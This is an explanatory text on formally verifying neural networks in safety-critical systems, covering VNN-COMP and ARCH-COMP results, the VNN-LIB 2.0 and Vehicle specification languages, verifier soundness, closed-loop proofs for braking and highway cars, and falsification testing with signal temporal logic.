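Probably no method is fast on every network. A set of test queries called SAT ReLU encodes 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, in small networks. 3-SAT asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations by OR. The network's inputs stand for the variables, and part of the network rejects any value other than 0 and 1, for example by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at those two values. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and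 no known algorithm does that in every case.

### VNN-COMP 2025

Researchers compare verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query and at most six hours per benchmark. Participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final queries.

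A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100 and the others a proportional score, with a minimum of 0.

Seven tools finished. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch and bound, won the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2, PyRAT 1,228.4, CORA 987.2, NNV 796.4, nnenum 740.3 and SobolBox 593.3. The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show how difficulty varies:

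| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Larger images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
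| VGG image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The VGG network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG query and fewer than two-thirds of the transformer queries. The main reasons probably lie in the queries and the type of network:

- **Width.** Some VGG queries change a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's units with a fixed sign. Others change all 150,528 values, so not every query is narrow. Every transformer query lets all 3,072 values change by up to 1/255.
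- **Operations.** A transformer multiplies computed values by each other, and products are hard to bound. If a lies between −1 and 1, then a × a lies between 0 and 1, but a method that ignores the connection between the two factors gives −1 to 1.
- **Selection.** The organisers of the transformer benchmark removed queries that simple bounds could prove, as well as those for which an attack found a counterexample. The 62.5% is therefore a share of hard queries, not of all images.
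- **Time.** The limit was 100 seconds for each transformer query, while the six-hour cap allowed an average of up to 20 minutes for each VGG query.

The result for VGG therefore doesn't mean that verifiers can handle any network of that size. The transformers also had only two or three layers, which made them much simpler than those in real products. They classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, even with just ten classes to choose from, so a proof that such a network's answer is stable would be of little use in a car.

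### The July 2026 results

The next competition had 13 tools, with 24 benchmarks in the main track and six in a second track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, with a score of 2,344.0 out of 2,400. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. On CIFAR-100 it solved 80%, up from 64.5%.

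Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with a score of 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It runs a standard search for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, and it solved 46% of the queries in the main track.

The harder queries included a new benchmark of image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be easy to prove robust. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 queries. Kaulen had first run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the properties for one network.

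Training a network so that its robustness can be proved also reduces its accuracy. With ε = 2/255, one of Kaulen's networks classified 83.5% of images correctly in a ten-class task, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, still a small change, the figures for a similar network fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. These were state-of-the-art results for networks of this kind. This trade-off would be hard to accept in a pedestrian detector, because a less accurate detector may miss more people even if its answers are more stable.

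### What VNN-LIB could not express

The first version of VNN-LIB was a short list of conditions on numbered inputs and outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four problems with it. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It assumed a single network with one input and one output array. It did not specify whether numbers were real numbers or a computer's rounded approximations. It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a verifier checked the property specified in the file. The first version was therefore not fully formal by the definition used for formal requirements.

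Engineers worked around the limits by building parts of the property into the network. The earlier property ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ compares an output with an input. To check it, an engineer could add a connection that carries x₁ to the end of the network, subtract it from the output, and check whether the result can be positive. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

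Another benchmark concerns a network that predicts how to run a power grid. The grid's constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the benchmark includes a second part, more complicated than the network itself, that calculates how badly each constraint is violated.

With this workaround, the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs in the product. A mistake in the added part changes the property being checked, and the query does not show the change. Monotonicity had the same problem because it compares two runs of one network, so engineers had to merge two copies into a larger network. The verifier then could not reuse results about one copy for the other.

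Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of version 2.0, announced its release on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside a network. The monotonicity requirement for the braking network looks like this, without the version line and the input bounds:

```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input A real [2])
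  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (< B[0] D[0]))
```

The first condition makes the pedestrian in run A at least as near as in run C, the second makes the speeds equal, and the third describes the violation, in which the car brakes less in run A than in run C. The phrase "equal-to" specifies that both declarations refer to the same network. A similar phrase covers networks with the same structure but different weights, which helps when comparing a network before and after retraining.

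Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and semantics, which Roy and colleagues also wrote in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs. But the meaning of a query still depends on what the network file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics yet. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must define and leave those definitions to ONNX. The arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines in the power-grid benchmark have to stay in the network.

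The competition adopted the new format quickly. By July 2026, every benchmark in its main track had a version in that format, and four of the six in the second track existed only in that format. The tools could read most of the new queries and used the older version for the rest.

### Vehicle and the gap between metres and network inputs

Requirements use units such as metres and seconds, but networks usually take rescaled numbers, because training works better when all inputs have a similar size. Suppose the software subtracts 50 from the distance and divides the result by 20 before passing it to the braking network. A distance of 24.9 metres becomes −1.255, so the query must use that number.

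An engineer who forgets this and writes "between 0 and 24.9" is asking about pedestrians between 50 and 548 metres away. The verifier will probably find a "violation", because the network rightly does not brake for them, and the engineer will notice the mistake. But if the requirement is that the car shall not brake for a pedestrian between 60 and 100 metres away, the same mistake produces a query about distances from 1,250 to 2,050 metres. If the network never brakes at such distances, the verifier proves the property, and the engineer wrongly believes that the car will not brake at 60 metres.

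Vehicle is a specification language designed to prevent such mistakes. Daggitt is also one of its developers, who call the problem the embedding gap. The engineer writes the rescaling once, as a function, and states the requirement in physical units:

for all d and v: 0 ≤ d ≤ 24.9 and 10 ≤ v ≤ 13.9 ⟹ network(rescale(d, v)) ≥ 0.9

Vehicle's compiler turns this into queries for a verifier and translates any counterexample back into metres. It can also turn the same requirement into a penalty for training and export the proved property to Agda, where an engineer can use it in a proof about the whole system. Someone must still check that the rescaling function matches the one in the product.

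Vehicle can link a requirement to a network's inputs only if someone can write the function that converts the quantities in the requirement into those inputs. For the braking network, this function is a subtraction and a division, but for a pedestrian detector it would have to turn "a child 20 metres ahead" into pixels. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks does this kind of conversion with a second network, placed in front of the one being checked. The second network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. The property to verify is that the distance estimated from the image stays close to the requested distance.

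This approach resembles the perception contract for the braking car, which limits the error in the reported distance. The approach also reduces thousands of pixel values to five inputs. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 queries. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and the "true" distance is the distance specified when generating the image. If the network never generates wet roads, or if it makes vehicles slightly too large, the proof does not apply to a real camera.

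Proofs about text can also miss relevant inputs. In the sentence-classification benchmark, researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the lists. A proof covers the whole box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but another rewording of the same sentence may fall outside it.

### When the verifier is wrong

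A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false proof is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample. The true number of false proofs may therefore be higher than the number known.

To look for false proofs, α,β-CROWN's developers created SoundnessBench, a set of queries with counterexamples that common search methods rarely find. In 2025, all 50 of its queries had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less impressive because its own developers made the benchmark, but the other tools' 30 false proofs are still errors.

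Some "proofs" are not intended to be certain. SobolBox estimates the output range from sampled inputs, and its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a similar option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor should therefore ask which tool and which method produced a proof.

Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, but networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 comes to 16,777,216 if the computer adds from left to right, but 16,777,218 if it adds the two ones first. Different processors add in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

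In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice. The strict scoring required an exact violation on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant scoring allowed an error of one in a million. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so they disagreed on at least 19. NNV got the top score of 100 on this benchmark under the strict scoring, but 0 under the tolerant scoring, which counted 19 of its proofs as wrong. The strict scoring also gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for their false proofs on SoundnessBench.

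The organisers changed the rules in 2026 because a tolerance can turn a true property into a false one. A counterexample now counts against another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any tolerance on a fixed software setup. One that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points but doesn't count against a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the limit may still depend on the machine.

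In 2026 they recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. They recorded none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. This is encouraging for Vibecheck, which was written largely by AI, but it does not rule out false proofs that nobody has exposed. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

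To reduce these risks, an engineer can prove a slightly stronger property, such as a braking command of at least 0.901 instead of 0.9. This leaves room for rounding if the rounding error is known to be smaller than the margin. Running a second verifier may also expose a bug in the first, but the two should not share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, use the same library for their bounds. Roy and colleagues also let whoever writes a query choose between real numbers and the network's own number format. The type "real" in the example above explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding.

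A stronger safeguard is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the toy network, the certificate would list the two cases and the inequalities to add in each:

- **x₁ ≥ x₂:** adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.
- **x₁ < x₂:** adding x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 gives x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that the formula for y is right in each, and that the sums are correct. It doesn't need the verifier's search methods, where bugs are likely. However, a certificate for a large network may contain an enormous number of cases, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about making such proofs smaller. The organisers of VNN-COMP call mandatory certificates a longer-term goal, so the 2026 competition still accepted proofs without them.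 A certificate also confirms only the query as written. If the engineer forgot to rescale the distance, the checker would still accept the proof, even though it would be about pedestrians more than a kilometre away.

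## Proving safety of a network acting in a control loop

Suppose a verifier has proved that the braking network outputs a command of at least 0.9 whenever the pedestrian is within 24.9 metres and the speed is between 10 and 13.9 metres per second. The car starts braking 18 metres from a pedestrian and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. After 6.7 metres its speed drops below 10 metres per second, so the proof no longer applies and the network may output anything. If it releases the brakes, the car hits the pedestrian about a second later, even though every output the proof covered was correct.

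Extending the query to all speeds would fix this example, but it would not show that a command of 0.9 at 24.9 metres is enough to stop the car. For that, a proof also needs a model of the vehicle, of other road users and of the sensors. In slightly simplified form, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of the loop like this:

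s′ = s + δ · f(s, g(h(s, z)))

The state s might consist of distance and speed, and z stands for conditions such as lighting. The sensor model h turns s and z into a measurement, the network g turns the measurement into a command, and f gives the resulting rate of change of the state. The step lasts δ seconds. A network verifier examines only g. Someone has to write or train h and f, and the proof applies to the real car only as far as these models match it.

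### Enclosing every reachable state

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could enter within a fixed time:

1. The engineer describes the starting states as a box, such as distances of 24 to 25 metres and speeds of 13 to 14 metres per second.
2. The tool bounds what the sensor could report from any state in the box.
3. It bounds the network's output for all those reports, using the methods of a network verifier.
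4. It bounds the car's motion under all those outputs, which gives a new box.
5. It checks whether the new box overlaps the unsafe states, then returns to step 2.

If no box overlaps the unsafe states, then no starting state in the first box can lead to a crash within the time analyzed. If a box does overlap them, a crash may be possible, or the box may be too large and include states the system cannot reach.

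Boxes become too large because each step starts from the previous step's approximation. If a controller halves a car's offset from the centre of its lane at every step, a car that starts between 0 and 1 metre from the centre is within about a millimetre of it after ten steps. But simple interval arithmetic treats the offset and the correction as unrelated. It subtracts a correction of 0 to 0.5 metres from an offset of 0 to 1, and gets a range from −0.5 to 1. The range grows by half at every step and is nearly 58 metres wide after ten.

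Tools reduce this error by recording how quantities depend on each other, splitting the starting box, or analysing several steps at once. They can also work backwards from the unsafe states. Still, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch says that in practice the analysis can cover only seconds of operation, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

### Proving safety for unlimited time

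Deductive proof avoids this limit by finding a condition that every step preserves. Differential dynamic logic (dL), one logic for such proofs, describes programs that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. In dL, [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of program α, and α* means running α any number of times.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the method with a toy car whose position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs again within T seconds. Its safe choices form a control envelope:

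p + Tv > 0

If the car is at 10 metres and T is 0.5 seconds, the controller may choose any velocity above −20 metres per second. The car then moves from p towards p + Tv, and both are positive, so its position stays positive until the next decision. The same argument applies to that decision and to every later one:

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 ⟹ [(choose v with p + Tv > 0; move for at most T seconds)*] p > 0

This proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope. To use a network g, an engineer only has to prove one more property:

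p > 0 ⟹ p + T · g(p) > 0

This is an open-loop query about single outputs, like those in the previous section. It is enough for safety because the requirement on each output comes from a proof about the whole loop. The ModelPlex technique derives such requirements from the dL model, and they can also serve as runtime monitors.

### The ABZ 2025 highway case

Prebet and colleagues applied this method to a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network controls a car's speed on a highway. Their model has two cars on a single straight lane and makes these assumptions:

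- Neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed.
- The other car may accelerate or brake at any time, with a deceleration of up to B.
- The network's car can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, which may be less than B. Its actual braking power may vary.
- The network's controller runs at least once every T seconds, at regular or irregular intervals.
- The controller knows the exact positions and speeds of both cars.

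Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the network's car, x₂ and v₂ those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The starting condition is that the cars do not overlap and that:

x₁ + v₁²/2b + L < x₂ + v₂²/2B

The left side is where the network's car would stop, plus one car length, and the right side is where the car ahead would stop if it braked as hard as possible. The theorem states that if this condition holds at the start and the controller stays inside the envelope, the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. A second theorem covers a car behind. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked each of the two main proofs in about 15 seconds.

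The envelope allows an acceleration only if the car could keep it up for T seconds and still brake in time. For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared, T is one second and L is 5 metres. The envelope then requires these gaps, measured from front bumper to front bumper:

| Action for the next second | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake | 38.8 m |
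| Keep the same speed | 68.8 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 103.8 m |

The model considers one other car at a time. If one car is close ahead and another close behind, the first theorem's fallback is to brake and the second's is to accelerate. Prebet and colleagues checked their networks only against the requirement for a car ahead.

### Two networks that left the envelope

The networks choose whether to brake, keep the same speed or accelerate. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller that makes this choice within the envelope is a special case of the controller in the theorem. The resulting requirement contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so they used their own tool, NCubeV.

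The first network had two layers of 256 units, and Prebet and colleagues saw no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. NCubeV then found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network left the envelope. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have avoided. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

Prebet and colleagues also ran 1,000 drives in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the network's car could brake only at b. It crashed in 996 of them. When software replaced every action outside the envelope with a safe one, it never crashed.

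Prebet and colleagues trained the second network with other cars braking hard more often, and gave it only 16 units per layer. The network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, which led to 4,852 crashes in the ordinary simulation and 8,713 with emergency stops. These counts do not show that the second network was worse than the first, because the second check covered up to five cars instead of two, and a region may describe a very rare situation.

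The theorem therefore holds for any controller that stays inside the envelope, but neither network stayed inside it. The analysis still found failures that had not appeared in 1,000 successful drives, and it gave a rule for overriding the network.

### Where the simulator differed from the model

Prebet and colleagues trace many of the failures to differences between the written specification, on which they based their model, and the simulator that trained the networks:

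- **Actions.** In the original simulator, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15. The researchers changed this setting before training their own networks.
- **Other cars.** A model designed to study traffic jams controlled the other cars, which hardly ever made emergency stops. The first network therefore had little chance to learn how to respond to one.
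- **Brakes.** Full braking power was always available in the simulator, but the specification allows it to be lower.
- **Starting positions.** The simulator seemed to use only a small part of the permitted range.
- **Motion.** The simulator moves cars in short jumps instead of continuously. If each jump uses the speed at its start, then with ten jumps a second, a car braking from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 91.5 metres to stop instead of 90.

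The last difference explains an apparent contradiction of the theorem. An emergency stop would not have prevented 221 of the second network's crashes. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used shorter jumps, but almost all the crashes that the network itself caused remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They also acknowledge that the model is not always right when a model and a simulator disagree. The study involved no real car, so it does not show how well either one matches real highway driving.

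### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results for systems with neural controllers. Four tools, all based on reachability analysis, took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. There were 12 benchmarks, and for ten of them at least one tool settled every version with a proof or a counterexample, although the tools simplified the pilot's choices in an aircraft benchmark. These five show the range of difficulty:

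| Benchmark | State variables | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller set of starting states |
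| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled it |

A system with few state variables can still be hard to verify. CartPole has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original four-dimensional box. In the docking benchmark, simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosing set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety rule, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance. JuliaReach proved this benchmark only for half the range of starting speeds.

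Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make its safety easier to prove. One benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained on sets and the other on points. CORA verified the first in 2.3 seconds but took nearly seven minutes for the second.

Assumptions about timing can also reverse a result. In the benchmarks, a controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, but immrax models the network as responding continuously. For a pendulum controller, immrax found a violation of a requirement that the other three tools proved. Each result may be correct for the timing it assumes, but a given product can match only one of these assumptions.

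The controllers had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, making them far smaller than the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the open-loop competition. Progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with five tools and the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as the year before, although JuliaReach cut its time on one of them from 40 minutes to 14.

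### From lidar rays to images

Most of these controllers receive quantities such as speed and angle directly. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tried to verify a small racing car that steered by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. The car drove at up to about 2.4 metres per second along corridors with right-angled turns. The requirement was that it stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

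Corridors are simple enough that a formula can give the length of each lidar ray from the car's position. But when the position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the verification tool, Verisig, has to follow each possibility separately. Verisig verified ten of 12 networks that used 21 rays. It almost finished one with 41 rays, but failed with 61. A full scan has 1,081 rays. The network took only about 10% of the computing time, and the models of the car and the lidar took the rest.

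The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 networks in each of two versions of the corridor. With most of the reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, compared with 72 in the unmodified corridor. The ten verified networks did about the same, with 90 and 64 safe runs out of 100, and one of them crashed every time in the unmodified corridor. The formula assumed that every ray came back from a wall, but shiny surfaces deflected some, so the lidar showed open space where there was a wall.

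By 2026, Akinwande and colleagues could analyse controllers with 1,025 to 3,073 inputs over 11.9 seconds. This is far more inputs than before, but the tasks are not directly comparable because the 2026 system has only two state variables, distance and speed, and its images come from a generative network instead of a formula.

### Generated images in place of a camera

In a proof, a generative network can replace the missing formula for a camera, as it did for single images in one of the open-loop benchmarks. In a closed loop, each generated image affects the car's motion and therefore the next image.

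Earlier studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which combine random numbers with the state to produce varied images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them does not show which weather or lighting it covers. The random numbers also make the reachable sets much larger.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers, so that each state produces exactly one image. On four tasks, this made the computed ranges of the robustness score 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, but it also means the proof covers no variation in light or weather.

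Akinwande and colleagues instead let a few physical conditions, such as lighting, vary within stated ranges. They tested their verification method on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided the possible starts into 10,000 cells:

| Images | Source | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
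| Greyscale | GAN from an earlier study | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour | New generative network | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The earlier study had left 3,868 greyscale cells unresolved. In the colour test, the researchers had so far analysed only three of the unresolved cells. The crashes are also less alarming than they look, because the model's maximum deceleration is 7.9 metres per second squared and, by a rough calculation, no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the possible starts.

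However, the colour results are for a simpler perception network, because the one in the original benchmark required too much computation to verify. The simpler network's average error in distance was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. Akinwande and colleagues also state that their guarantees hold only for the system with generated images. They trained the generative network on frames from a simulator, and nothing formally connects its images to those of a real camera.

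A generative network therefore replaces one assumption about sensing with another. A perception contract assumes a limit on error, which an engineer can test in metres on a track. With generated images, the engineer assumes that they include everything the camera might show that would affect the network, which is harder to measure. The new colour images scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, but that score doesn't measure whether the differences affect braking.

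Geng and colleagues use a more relevant measure, the change in the controller's command when a generated image replaces an original. They also train their generative network to keep this change small. When they gave this goal too much weight, the commands matched but the images became much less accurate. They warn that the generative network then fits one controller instead of the camera, so an engineer could not safely reuse it after retraining the controller.

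### Assumptions to look for

Anyone who assesses a closed-loop proof should be able to find answers to these questions in it:

| Assumption | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Where may the system start? | Geng and colleagues' braking test starts only 6 to 8 metres from the stopped vehicle |
| Duration | How long does the guarantee last? | A proof for 5 seconds does not cover the sixth |
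| Vehicle | What is the weakest braking that the model allows? | On ice, a car may not achieve the deceleration b in the highway theorem |
| Other road users | What may they do? | In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead slows down in only one way |
| Sensing | Which errors may the sensors make? | The highway model allows none |
| Timing | How often does the controller act, and how late may it be? | The pendulum result depended on this |
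| Network | Is it the network in the product, with the same weights? | A smaller network may be easier to verify but less accurate |
| Requirement | Does it include doing the job? | A car that always brakes satisfies the highway theorem for a car ahead |

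## Testing against formal requirements and monitoring in operation

Closed-loop proofs have so far covered small controllers in simple environments. For a complete driving system, engineers must rely mostly on tests. A formal requirement makes those tests more informative because a program can score each run against it.

### The robustness score

The robustness score of signal temporal logic (STL) is positive if a run satisfies a requirement and negative if the run violates it. A tool starts with the simplest parts of the formula and combines their scores:

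| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| gap ≥ 5 | gap − 5 |
| not φ | Minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The higher of the two scores |
| always φ | The lowest score of φ at any moment |
| eventually φ | The highest score of φ at any moment |

Suppose the gap to the car ahead must always be at least 5 metres, and the gaps measured in a test drive are 12, 8, 6.5 and 7 metres. The margins are then 7, 3, 1.5 and 2 metres, and the score for "always" is the lowest margin, 1.5. If the gap must also reach 10 metres at some point, the margins for that second requirement are 2, −2, −3.5 and −3, and the score for "eventually" is the highest margin, 2. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the lower score, 1.5, and joining them with "or" gives the higher, 2.

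The score is a cautious estimate of how far the measurements could change before the result changes, as *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) explains. With a score of 1.5, every gap could be almost 1.5 metres smaller and the drive would still pass. But the score covers only the sampled moments. If the samples are half a second apart and the gap can change by 10 metres a second, the gap could have dropped to 4.25 metres between the last two samples.

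The score for "always" also depends only on the worst moment. A gap of 4.9 metres scores −0.1 whether it lasts a tenth of a second or ten minutes.

A more awkward flaw appears when a formula mixes units. Suppose the car must keep a gap of at least 5 metres and stay at least 2 seconds from a collision. At its worst moment, the gap is 6.5 metres and a collision is 2.5 seconds away. The margins are 1.5 and 0.5, and the score is the smaller of the two, the time margin of 0.5. If the engineer measures time in milliseconds, the time margin becomes 500, so the score is now the gap margin of 1.5. The drive passes either way, but anyone who uses the score to decide what to test next will look at the gap instead of the time.

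*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which a car must stay below a speed of 50 for 10 seconds or its engine must exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute within 30 seconds. In one run, the car reaches a speed of only 5 and the engine only 1,000 revolutions per minute. The margins are 45 and −1,700, so the score is 45. This looks like a near miss next to engine speeds in the thousands, but it is close to the highest possible speed margin of 50. Dividing each margin by the range it can take reduces the problem, but someone has to choose the ranges.

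The STL version of the braking requirement has this flaw too, because it combines a distance with a deceleration. A car that doesn't brake scores −1 whether the pedestrian is 10 metres or 2 metres away.

### Searching for the worst scenario

Falsification is a search for a scenario that violates a requirement. Since a low score means that a run came close to failing, the search looks for the scenario with the lowest score:

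1. An engineer writes the requirement in STL and describes the permitted scenarios, with a range for everything that may vary.
2. A sampler picks a value from each range.
3. A simulator runs the system in that scenario.
4. A monitor calculates the score of the run.
5. If the score is negative, the scenario is a counterexample. Otherwise, the sampler uses the scores so far to pick new values, and the search returns to step 3 until it runs out of time.

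Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios. *Scenic* (2020) defines each program as a probability distribution over scenes, so one program stands for many scenarios. For the braking car, a short program could place a pedestrian 15 to 60 metres ahead, walking at 0.5 to 3 metres per second. The industry standard language is OpenSCENARIO. According to *VAST* (2026), OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes fixed scenarios and version 2.0 added constraints, but Scenic is better suited to random sampling.

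The VerifAI toolkit carries out the rest of the loop by drawing scenarios from a Scenic program, running them in a simulator and evaluating the requirement. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes samplers that use these results to choose later scenarios. One of them, based on the cross-entropy method, concentrates on regions where earlier scores were low. VerifAI can also collect the counterexamples in a table to find what they have in common, and use them to produce more training data (*VERIFAI*, 2019).

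The choice of sampler matters a lot. In one benchmark, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A scenario consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the time limit and scores 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores −0.21, so this scenario is a counterexample.

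*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to choose inputs that might make a simulated car violate a formal requirement. GPT-5 mini was given the input names "throttle" and "brake", which may have helped, since most drivers would try full throttle first. It found a violation on its first try in all ten attempts. In the results the paper cites for comparison, random sampling found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, and FReaK, a tool that learns a simplified model of the car, needed 4.8 simulations on average.

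The language model came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements. On four others it found no violations in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each, although FReaK found violations of all four every time. Two of these four requirements concern the car's gears. Because gear numbers are whole numbers, the score stays the same over large ranges of throttle settings and cannot guide the search.

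### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no violation because none exists, because violations are rare, or because the sampler was unsuitable. Random sampling would have suggested that the benchmark car could not exceed 120. *Part-X* (2021) calls this lack of a guarantee a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification.

A statistical guarantee requires a different kind of test. The engineer draws scenarios independently from a fixed distribution and does not steer towards failures. If all n runs succeed, then with 95% confidence the probability of failure is at most:

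1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 runs, this is about 0.3%. A guided search of 1,000 runs gives no such figure, because its scenarios do not come from the fixed distribution, but it may be better at finding rare failures. If one drive in 100,000 fails, 1,000 random drives have only about a 1% chance of including a failure, so engineers have good reason to use both methods. *Part-X* combines the two aims in an algorithm that searches for violations, estimates a bound on their probability and identifies the regions where they may occur.

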